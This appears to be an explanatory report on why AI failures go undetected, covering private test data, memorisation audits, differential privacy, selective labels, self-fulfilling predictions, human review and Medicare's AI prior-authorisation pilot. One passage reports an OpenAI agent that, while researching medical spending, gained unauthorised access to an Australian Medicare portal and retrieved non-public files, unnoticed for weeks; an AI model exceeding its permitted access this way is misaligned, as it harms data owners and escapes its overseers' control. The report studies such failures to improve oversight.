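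Outsiders lack this material because the conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of about three on average, better than one might expect from such old data. But for six behaviours that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works through long tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. Few people used chatbots for that kind of work when WildChat was collected.

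## How private data limit testing and hide leaks

Privacy keeps realistic test data from developers as well as outsiders. The limits are tightest for sensitive data, meaning records whose exposure or misuse harms the people they describe, such as health, financial or legal records. A system that handles such records may have faults that its developers lacked the data to find. It can also fail by giving a true answer that reveals something the reader had no right to know.

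### Tests without real records

Few studies of medical language models test them on real patient data. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024 and found that 5 per cent used real patient data. A larger review, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), covered 4,609 studies published up to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (23 per cent) used real patient data, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks.

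The difference between 5 and 23 per cent is not a reliable measure of progress, because the two periods overlap, Chen's team used language models to help with the review, and the teams may have counted different things as real data. Reviews of single specialties support the higher figure, though. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* found that 45 of 187 studies used real data, with another 48 described too vaguely to classify, and *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* found that about a third of 31 did. At least a quarter of the studies in Chen's review also had a sample size below 30. By the rule of three, even 30 cases without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent.

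Privacy only partly explains why researchers test models on exam questions instead of real patient records. Exam questions are free and come with an answer key, so researchers might prefer them anyway. More teams are also getting access to real records. *Considerations for Patient Privacy of Large Language Models in Health Care* counts 464 studies that used protected health information between 2022 and 2025, more than half published in 2025.

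Privacy removes some kinds of records more than others. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* used real notes from hospitals and clinics in Wisconsin and Illinois to test summaries of patients' earlier visits. It left out psychiatry notes, and cites extra legal protection as the reason for excluding psychotherapy notes. The test therefore did not measure how well the system summarises a psychiatric history, where an omission could be dangerous.

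OpenAI's simulation of a release has a similar gap. It omitted enterprise customers, programming-interface (API) traffic and file attachments, which are the most likely routes for a hospital's or law firm's records to reach a model. Williams and colleagues also left out Temporary Chats, which people may choose because the subject is sensitive. The attachments were missing for a technical reason rather than a privacy one, but the effect on coverage is the same.

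Developers often fill such gaps with synthetic records, generated by a program to resemble real ones. For *MedEval* (2023), researchers synthesised clinical data and had people inspect it before giving any of it to commercial models such as ChatGPT. This approach is weakest for rare cases. A disease that affects one patient in 20,000 has a 61 per cent chance of being absent from a set of 10,000 real records, and a generator that learned only from that set would then have no example to imitate. If the set contains one such patient, a faithful imitation of their record could expose them. Somebody also has to check that the synthetic records are realistic, but only 44 per cent of the studies in *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (2025) included any human evaluation.

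De-identified records are real records with names and other identifying details removed. They are usually better test material, but the deletions can remove information that a test needs. One standard method under US health-privacy rules deletes every part of a date except the year. Testers then can't check whether a model confuses a drug the patient stopped in March with one they started in April. Deletion also doesn't guarantee anonymity, since a rare disease and an unusual occupation may together be enough to identify somebody.

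Hospitals can instead keep a realistic test private and publish only the scores. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) describes MedHELM, a Stanford ranking of language models on medical tasks. Of its 35 benchmarks, 14 are private, seven require approval and 14 are public. Keeping a test private also makes its answers less likely to end up in a model's training data, but it prevents outsiders from checking the answer key for mistakes.

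### Memorised secrets

Records that are too private to test on may still be in the training data, and a model can memorise parts of them. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a US social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news, then trained a small language model on the text. The model had about 600,000 parameters, too few to store the whole text. Yet when they typed the start of the sentence and the first three digits, it supplied the other six.

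A test score cannot show that a model has memorised a secret, because the score is an average over other text in which the secret never appears. Carlini and colleagues trained two models to nearly the same accuracy and found that they differed greatly in how strongly they had memorised an inserted phrase. Stopping the training earlier did not prevent memorisation, because it increased while the model was still improving on unfamiliar text and stopped increasing when the improvement stopped.

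To measure memorisation, they add a "canary" to the training data, a made-up secret such as "The random number is 281265017". After training, they calculate how probable the model considers that sentence and every other sentence of the same form, and rank them from most to least probable. Comparing sentences of the same form matters because a model will find "Mary had a little lamb" more probable than a random phrase whether or not it was in the training data. If *R* is the set of possible secrets, then

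exposure = log₂|*R*| − log₂(rank)

Suppose the canary is a four-digit code, so there are 10,000 possibilities and log₂|*R*| is 13.3. If the true code ranks first, its exposure is 13.3, the maximum. If it ranks 100th, its exposure is 13.3 − 6.6 = 6.7. Finding it would then take 100 attempts by following the model's ranking, compared with about 5,000 on average by guessing at random. If the model has learned nothing about the code, the code will typically rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1.

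The ranking can reveal memorisation that a direct question would miss. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses it to detect slight increases in the probability of a secret that the model never produces when asked. Exposure figures from different tests are not comparable, because the maximum depends on the number of alternatives. In *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), each canary competes with 100 variants, so exposure peaks at 6.7, when the model ranks the true secret first. Carlini's team measured an exposure of 10 in Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, after inserting a secret 10,000 times, but that secret was still far from extractable. Canaries that appeared only once in a billion sequences showed no sign of memorisation.

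Models can leak real secrets as well as planted ones. Carlini and colleagues trained models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, an energy company whose correspondence a US regulator had published. They recovered from the models three of ten credit card and social security numbers in the emails.

Those models were tiny by current standards, and each learned from one person's mailbox. But according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025) and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google's models of that year reproduced long passages of training text much less often than earlier ones, and Google saw no personal information in the passages it classed as memorised. Approximate copies were roughly 24 times as common as exact ones in the Gemma models, so a search for exact copies alone would have missed most of the copying. These checks measure how often models copy training text across a large sample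 of outputs, so they are weak evidence about whether a determined person could extract one particular secret.

Memorisation is harder to detect in models trained on hospital records, because a model may guess a patient's diagnosis correctly from general medical knowledge. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, avoided this problem by giving each patient a random yes-or-no label, which medical knowledge could not predict. They trained models on MIMIC-IV, a research collection of hospital records, and tested whether the models could recover the labels. For patients in the training data, the AUC rose from 0.512 to 0.549, while for other patients it stayed at chance (0.5). A model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients recovered the labels almost perfectly, which confirms that the test can detect strong memorisation.

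Stibbe and colleagues interpret the result as weak memorisation across the group, with no reliable disclosure about any individual under the attacks they tried. The AUC alone would also fit a worse situation. Suppose that the model had perfectly memorised the labels of 5 per cent of patients and learned nothing about the rest. If one patient with each label is drawn at random, the chance that at least one of the two is memorised is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The model ranks those pairs correctly and guesses on the others, so the AUC is

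0.0975 + 0.9025 × 0.5 = 0.549

An audit needs to report results for the most exposed patients as well as the average. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) reports a separate check of patients aged 85 and over, which found no memorised cases. The check covered conditions that only a few per cent of those patients had, so it could easily have missed a rare leak.

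### Differential privacy

Developers can delete sensitive passages before training, but filters miss unfamiliar formats and typing errors. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It requires that adding or removing any one record make little difference to the probability of any result of training. Let *D* and *D*′ be two data sets that differ in one record, *A* a training procedure that involves some randomness, and *S* any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

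Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, including a person's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. If ε is 5, the limit rises to 148 times, so the guarantee is very weak.

The usual method is to limit how much any one example can affect the updates that training makes to a model's parameters, then add enough random noise to mask a single example's contribution.

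The guarantee covers one record at a time, so a secret that appears in 50 records has much weaker protection unless the developer treats them as one unit. It also doesn't prevent people from drawing conclusions about someone from general patterns. A model that learns that smoking causes lung cancer reveals something about every smoker, including those whose records were not in its training data.

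In Carlini's experiments, a model trained in the ordinary way had an exposure of 31, and the team could extract the secret. With strict differential privacy (ε = 0.65), exposure fell to 1.1, but test loss, a measure of prediction error, was 44 per cent higher than with ordinary training. A version with far less noise had an exposure of 2.8 and a loss 8 per cent higher. Its ε was a billion, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, but the extraction method still failed. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a much larger model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Google detected no memorisation in it, but reports that such models still perform worse than models trained without differential privacy.

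That loss of accuracy can fall mostly on small groups. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that accuracy dropped much more for under-represented groups than for others. One model that classified faces by gender was already less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and private training widened the gap. In *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2021), Suriyakumar and colleagues trained private models to read X-rays and predict deaths in hospital. Accuracy fell steeply, and the predictions depended disproportionately on the largest demographic groups.

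Part of the reason follows from the definition. Leaving δ aside, applying the guarantee once per record shows that removing *k* records can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most exp(*k*ε). If ε is 0.1 and only five patients in the training data have some disease, the limit for removing all five is 1.65. The model must turn out much the same with or without them, so it can't learn much about the disease from their records. For 100 patients, the limit is about 22,000, which allows the model to learn much more.

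An overall score barely changes with such damage, so a developer who adopts differential privacy needs separate results for small groups. The patients in those groups may be the ones whose records are hardest to obtain for testing.

### Leaks that look like ordinary answers

Differential privacy limits only what a model retains from training. Many products also open emails, documents or web pages while they work on a request, and they can leak this content without the model having memorised it. A tester who marked summaries only for accuracy would pass an accurate summary of a confidential email, because it looks like an accurate summary of any other email.

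Organisations can label emails as confidential and set a policy that is supposed to keep Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, from processing them. In early 2026, a code error led Copilot to summarise labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such policies. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers first raised the problem on 21 January and that Microsoft's advisory to administrators is dated 3 February. Some coverage treats the date of the first customer reports as the date the fault began. According to TechInformed, Microsoft did not disclose in its service notices when the defect entered the software, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

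Microsoft confirmed the fault on 18 February and said nobody had gained access to anything they were not already authorised to see. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026), a critical blog post, replies that this misses the purpose of the labels. If Microsoft is right, the fault was far less serious than a public leak, because no stranger read the messages. But customers had set a rule about what software could do with their text, and Copilot broke that rule for at least 13 days before the advisory.

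A test with labelled messages in the inbox would have missed the fault, which seems to have affected only two other folders. An administrator could adapt Carlini's canary to cover every folder by putting a labelled email with an invented phrase in each one and regularly asking the assistant about those emails. If the phrase appears in an answer, the protection has failed, but the test has put no real secret at risk.

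In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said much the same when he announced the breach, but added that investigations were continuing.

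| | Copilot fault | Medicare portal breach |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Not disclosed | 19 June 2026 |
| Discovery | Customers' reports, 21 January 2026 | OpenAI's internal review, by 12 August |
| Notice to those affected | Advisory to administrators, 3 February | Email to the agency, 10 September |
| Public confirmation | Microsoft, 18 February | Prime minister, 24 September |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, which it discovered through a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. It then took at least another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

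Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On 10 November his government announced plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report such incidents rapidly. That could shorten the 29 days, but it would not shorten the first 54, when OpenAI apparently did not know there was anything to report. A summary of medical spending would look much the same whether its figures came from public pages or from files the agent had no right to open. Somebody has to check which files the agent opened, as well as what it wrote, to tell the difference.

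### Testing on real records under protection

Testers can reduce the privacy problem by running the model where the records are held. A trusted research environment is a secure system in which approved researchers can work with records but can normally take out only results that staff have checked. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports a test of this kind on data from 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. Their records had a mean of about 1,000 events each, and invented scenarios seldom come close to that level of detail.

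Privacy protections limited this test too. The records contained only coded entries, not the free text in which doctors explain their reasoning, so the test could not detect a model's mistakes in reading such notes. The researchers' access ended after five months, so they would need new permission to test a later model on the same records. 27 per cent of the population lived in the most deprived tenth of English areas, so the results might not hold in a wealthier region.

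Commercial models are also difficult to test because the developer will not usually hand over the model and the hospital may not send out its records. One solution is a computing platform that both sides trust. For *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models*, researchers in San Francisco kept all patient data on the university's secure systems or on platforms that met US health-privacy rules, and an ethics board waived patient consent.

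Several hospitals can also run the same test locally and share only their totals, which is called federated evaluation. This produces a larger and more varied sample without moving any records. But totals can conceal the cause of a failure. The radiologist who discovered that a model was missing collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain did so by looking at the images it got wrong. Hospitals that shared only totals would need someone at each site to examine the errors this way.

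Even a total can identify someone if it is small. If a hospital reports one failure among patients with a very rare disease, colleagues may know who that patient is. Hospitals often withhold small counts for this reason, but those are the counts that reveal failures in rare groups. They can instead publish counts with differential privacy by adding random noise. Because one patient can change a count by at most one, noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε is enough, which is 2.8 if ε is 0.5. Noise of this size hardly affects a count of 500 failures, but it makes a count of four failures among ten patients almost meaningless.

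Pooling the hospitals' counts recovers much of the lost precision. If 20 hospitals each have ten such patients and the model fails on four in ten, the true total is 80 failures among 200 patients. If each hospital adds its own noise, the total has a standard deviation of about 13 failures, or 6 percentage points on a failure rate of 40 per cent. That is precise enough to show that the model is unsafe for these patients, if the hospitals agreed in advance to count them separately.

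## Why errors go unnoticed after release

Hospitals can pool counts only of failures that somebody has noticed, either because a reviewer questioned a wrong output or because later events proved it wrong. Somebody must then record what happened, attribute it to the system rather than to bad luck, and tell a person who can fix the fault. If each of these four steps happens half the time, only one error in 16 reaches that person.

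### Silent errors and late outcomes

A silent error is a wrong output that triggers no alarm and looks like a correct one. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives the example of a New York lawyer who filed a brief in 2023 citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. The citations looked real, so rereading the brief would not have exposed them, and somebody had to look the cases up.

Bajaj classed 53 per cent of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that people discovered them only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The figure reflects one researcher's judgement of a small collection. Because the collection is public, it also leaves out every error that nobody has discovered, so it is weak evidence of how many errors are silent overall.

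Bajaj also distinguishes failures that monitoring an available signal would reveal from failures that no available signal can reveal. A program that checked citations against a legal database could have caught the invented cases. A lender, however, cannot check today whether a borrower will repay a loan next year. If it accepts 700 applicants a month and needs a year to see who defaults, it will have made 8,400 loans with a faulty model before the first month's results are complete. It could watch for missed payments in the first three months instead, but a model that predicts those well may still be poor at predicting default.

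### Selective labels

Some outcomes never occur because the system's decision prevents them. The decisions being evaluated therefore also determine which cases get a ground truth, which statisticians call the selective labels problem.

Suppose a lender's model accepts 700 of 1,000 applicants and refuses the other 300. Of those it accepts, 35 default, while 200 of those it refuses would have repaid.

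| | Would repay | Would default | What the lender's records contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 665 | 35 | 665 repayments, 35 defaults |
| Refused | 200 | 100 | No outcomes |

The lender's records show 35 mistakes in 700 decisions, an accuracy of 95 per cent, but the model actually made 235 mistakes in 1,000, an accuracy of 76.5 per cent. The records would be the same whether all of the refused applicants would have repaid or none of them, so the true number of mistakes could be anything from 35 to 335. A larger sample would not narrow that range, because it would give the lender a more precise default rate for accepted customers but no information about the applicants it refused.

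The figures a lender can see may improve while its decisions get worse. If the lender refuses another 100 people, of whom 15 would have defaulted, the default rate among its customers falls from 5 to 3.3 per cent. But wrong decisions rise from 235 to 305, because the other 85 would have repaid, bringing the total of such people refused to 285. Retraining on the lender's own records may entrench the mistake. If the model refuses everyone with a short credit history, the new training data will contain nobody with a short history who repaid. A lender that can see the loans refused applicants took out elsewhere recovers part of the missing information, though those loans may have had different terms.

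### Self-fulfilling predictions

In other cases the outcome does arrive, but people's response to the prediction helped cause it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how a model can then harm patients while still looking accurate.

In one example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer to relieve their symptoms. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that uses the tumour's growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so the hospital uses the model's predictions to withhold treatment from patients who have them. But these tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the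 patients it was helping.

In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everybody gets radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Under the new policy, 60 of the first group still survive, but only 20 of the second, so 20 more patients die within six months. The model ranks patients exactly as before, yet its AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the group it predicted would do badly now does worse.

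Checking calibration, which means comparing predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, would give some warning here, because the model predicted 40 per cent survival for the second group and the hospital observed 20 per cent. However, a beneficial model also disturbs calibration. If doctors give preventive drugs to the patients with the highest predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, the predictions will be too high and the AUC may fall. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for the simple setting they study, that a model which is well calibrated before and after its introduction has made no difference to outcomes. If the hospital responded to the mismatch by retraining on recent records, it would make matters worse, because the new model would predict 20 per cent survival for these patients and look well calibrated again.

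The proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. The simulations produced harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment helped on average. They don't measure how often this happens in hospitals.

The mechanism is plausible in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10 per cent chance of survival. If the rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, and ECMO technology then improves, nobody will notice that these patients' prospects with it have improved too. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) examines a case in which doctors predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and therefore withdraw life support. The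 patient dies, so the prediction looks correct whether or not it was. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that withdrawing support prevents learning even when the patient would have died anyway, because the doctors cannot find out that they were right.

Comparing each group's outcomes before and after the model's introduction would expose the radiotherapy failure, but other changes over that period may also have affected outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly selects the caregivers who get access to the model. Any difference in outcomes between the patients of caregivers with and without access then reflects the use of the model, regardless of how accurate its predictions look.

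### What monitoring can detect without outcomes

Developers usually receive a constant supply of new inputs but see very few of the outcomes that would show whether the system's predictions were right. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that accuracy cannot be estimated from the inputs alone without further assumptions about what has changed.

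A crude model that predicts flu for every patient with a cough illustrates the reason. In its test, 200 of 1,000 patients had flu. A cough was present in 160 of them and in 160 of the 800 patients without flu, so the model was right about 800 patients, or 80 per cent. The next winter, the share of patients with a cough rises from 32 to 50 per cent. There are at least three possible explanations for this increase.

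| What changed | Patients with flu, per 1,000 | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More people with coughs came in, each as likely to have flu as before | 279 | 72% |
| Flu spread, with its usual symptoms | 500 | 80% |
| A cold spread among people without flu | 200 | 62% |

The clinic's computer receives the same inputs in all three cases, 500 patients with a cough and 500 without, so no calculation on those inputs can tell the cases apart. The first two rows show covariate shift and label shift. The clinic could make a correct estimate under either assumption if it knew the assumption was true. Garg and colleagues show that a method that is right under one assumption is wrong under the other.

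They nevertheless offer a practical method that often works. On labelled test data, they set a confidence threshold so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate. If the model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the least confident 10 per cent of cases fall below the threshold. They then use the share of new cases below that threshold as their estimate of the new error rate. On standard collections of images and text, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. For the flu model, though, the method would give the same estimate for all three winters, because the model's confidence depends only on whether the patient coughs.

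Drift alarms compare recent inputs or outputs with earlier ones and alert staff when they differ. They can detect a broken sensor, an empty field in the records or a new kind of scanner. A simple count would have caught the jump in Epic's sepsis alerts in early 2020, when the share of patients with an alert more than doubled. But drift alarms cannot detect a change in what the inputs mean if the inputs look the same. They also miss any fault that was there from the start. For example, if a model has always missed collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain, its monitoring charts will stay flat while it continues to miss them.

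Many changes are also harmless, so the best response to an alarm is to collect new labels. The clinic could test 400 randomly chosen patients for flu and measure the model's accuracy to within about 4 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish the three explanations. Garg and colleagues agree that collecting new labels is the straightforward answer, but warn that it is often too slow and expensive, especially if conditions keep changing.

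### The human check

Organisations often rely on a person to catch the errors that automatic monitoring misses. If the system is good, those errors are rare, and people are bad at spotting rare things. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search pictures for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that these volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did.

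Experts also miss more targets when those targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe compared how specialists read the same mammograms in their ordinary work, where cancer is rare, and in a set where it was common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the specialists missed 30 per cent of the cancers when cancer was rare and 12 per cent when it was common. People may miss even rarer targets more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) links such misses to drifting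 attention, so boredom may be part of the cause.

If the same pattern holds for people who check AI output, improving a model makes its checker less effective. In 10,000 outputs, a model that is wrong half the time makes 5,000 errors, and a checker who misses 7 per cent of them lets 350 through. A model that is wrong 1 per cent of the time makes 100 errors, and a checker who misses 30 per cent of them lets 30 through. The better model is still much safer, but while its errors fall by a factor of 50, the errors that get past the checker fall only by a factor of about 12.

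People who see an AI's answer also tend to accept it, a habit known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

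| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the damage from bad advice, because good advice probably raised the figures in the middle column. The radiologists' unaided accuracy would be a better comparison. The advice in the experiment was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, which might have made the radiologists more suspicious of it than they would be at work.

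A more recent experiment, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), included a group who worked without AI. Participants classified samples by their proportions of dark and light cells. On the type of sample where the simulated AI gave wrong advice, people with the AI made errors 32 per cent of the time if they had been warned that it could make mistakes and 35 per cent if they had not, compared with 4 per cent for people working alone. The warning helped more in a later phase, which measured how far people had absorbed the AI's bias. The error rate there was 15 per cent with the warning, 24 per cent without it and 6 per cent for people who had never had the AI. These figures are averages, and individuals differed enormously in how often they deferred to the AI.

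### When human review helps

Checking can still improve results overall. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a study in which an AI assistant made pathologists more accurate on average, but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. An organisation that measured only average accuracy would see the improvement but not the errors on hard cases.

The cell experiment suggests that useful review requires people to reach their own judgement before they see the AI's. Those who worked alone got nearly all of the critical samples right. Forming an independent judgement takes about as much effort as doing the work without AI, so it suits a sample of cases, or the few decisions that could do grave harm, better than every output. Reviewers also need the original evidence, because a doctor who sees only a fluent summary of a patient's notes cannot tell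 what it left out.

Several obvious remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists attempts to make people wait before answering, to record them on video and to show them which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at. None removed the effect, and studies disagree on whether a second searcher helps. Adding extra targets did help in the paper's own experiment, in which 102 students looked for a T among L-shapes, with a T in 10 per cent of the displays. When the researchers added 50 displays, all or half of which contained a T, and told the students after each of these whether a T was present, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. They also searched for about a quarter of a second longer before deciding that there was no T.

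Airports test their screeners by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A hospital could likewise mix known errors into the AI outputs that its staff check, as long as it removes them before they affect anyone. It could also use the planted errors to estimate how many real errors staff miss. If staff catch 35 of 50 planted errors, they are catching about 70 per cent. If they caught 14 real errors over the same period, there were probably about 20, and about six got through.

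That estimate is sound only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The benefit to attention also depends on how similar the planted errors are to the real ones. Becker and colleagues found that extra targets helped people find similar targets but did little for different ones, so planting familiar errors will not prepare a reviewer for an unfamiliar failure mode. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets also led to more false alarms in earlier experiments by Wolfe's team, although the students in Becker's study had very few.

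### Complaints in the US Medicare pilot

Errors that get past internal checks may still come to light if the people they affect complain. A current US programme shows how much complaints can reveal. Medicare is the federal health insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In January 2026 it began a pilot in six states that requires doctors to get approval before they provide certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private contractors assess the requests with the help of AI. A human clinician must review every denial, but the contractors earn a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for treatments.

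Doctors soon reported decisions that made no sense. KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* quotes James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa. The contractor denied his request, citing numbness, although he had documented four times that the patient had none. A doctor in Arizona requested a neck injection for a patient and received a denial about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that the AI garbled the records, but the head of the Oklahoma contractor says he has not heard of such errors.

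Complaints like these are good evidence that a particular decision was wrong, but they don't reliably show why. The doctor cannot see whether the mistake came from the model, the clinician who reviewed its output or a clerk. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* traces some of the pilot's delays to an unfinished web portal in Ohio and a billing mismatch in Arizona, neither of which involved the AI model.

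People can also complain only about decisions they know of. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that the agency that runs Medicare sent warning letters to four of the six contractors. On 27 February it told Zyter, the Arizona contractor, it had learned that no decision letters had gone out to doctors or patients. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Even so, patients cannot appeal a denial they have not received.

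Patients and doctors contest few of the denials made by private Medicare Advantage plans. According to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026), they appealed against 11.7 per cent of denials in 2023, and 81.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Out of every 1,000 denials, about 117 were appealed and 96 of those appeals succeeded, while the other 883 denials were not reviewed. An insurer could assume that all 883 were correct and say that fewer than 10 per cent of its denials were wrong, while a critic could assume that they were wrong as often as the appealed ones and say that more than 80 per cent were.

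Some patients never appear in the denial records because their doctors stop requesting the treatment. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a comparison of the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the pilot's first six months, patients received 15 per cent fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20 per cent fewer of the other targeted treatments. The lead author, Hannah Neprash, says the researchers cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Like the lender, Medicare can count what it did not pay for, but not how the patients would have fared with treatment. Researchers could find some of the missing outcomes by following patients in both groups of states for longer and counting their later operations and hospital stays.

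Wrong approvals can also go unnoticed because no one complains about them. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the government. About a month before the experiment launched, the Ohio contractor warned that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. EFF reports that the contractor planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. A patient who had a useless procedure as a result would have little reason to suspect the system.

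### A shared reporting network

One clinic may see a strange error once and dismiss it. The hospitals with Therac-25 machines had this problem, and the manufacturer made it worse by telling them there had been no similar cases. A reporting network outside the manufacturer's control lets someone compare cases from different sites.

ECRI, a US non-profit that works on patient safety, has run a reporting network for medical devices since 1972. In 2026 it extended the network to errors and near misses involving AI. Hospitals and clinicians report in confidence, ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report, and ECRI warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators of any hazards they find. One well-described case can be enough to identify a failure mode, so these networks are especially valuable for faults too rare to appear in any single hospital's statistics.

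Incident reports cannot measure a failure rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported or how many times people used the tool without trouble. If reports double, errors may have doubled or clinicians may have become more alert to them. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. Over the past year, 31 per cent had come across an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 per cent had not, and 35 per cent were unsure. Nine per cent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small and people chose whether to answer, but the share who were unsure suggests that some errors may go unreported because nobody recognises them.

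### Random audits

A random audit can find errors that nobody has noticed. The auditor picks decisions at random and has experts judge them without seeing the AI's answer. EFF's documents show that two of the Medicare contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the pilot's first three months. If experts reviewed a random sample of 400 of those denials and judged 52 to be wrong, the estimated error rate would be 13 per cent, give or take about 3 points. That would mean roughly 2,600 wrong denials, most of which might never have been appealed.

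The figure of 13 per cent is realistic. A 2022 report by a government inspector general, cited in Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI*, found that 13 per cent of the requests denied by Medicare Advantage insurers had met Medicare's rules. The success rate of appeals is far higher, probably in part because people appeal when they have a strong case. But the two figures cover different periods, and an appeal can succeed because the doctor has sent in new documents.

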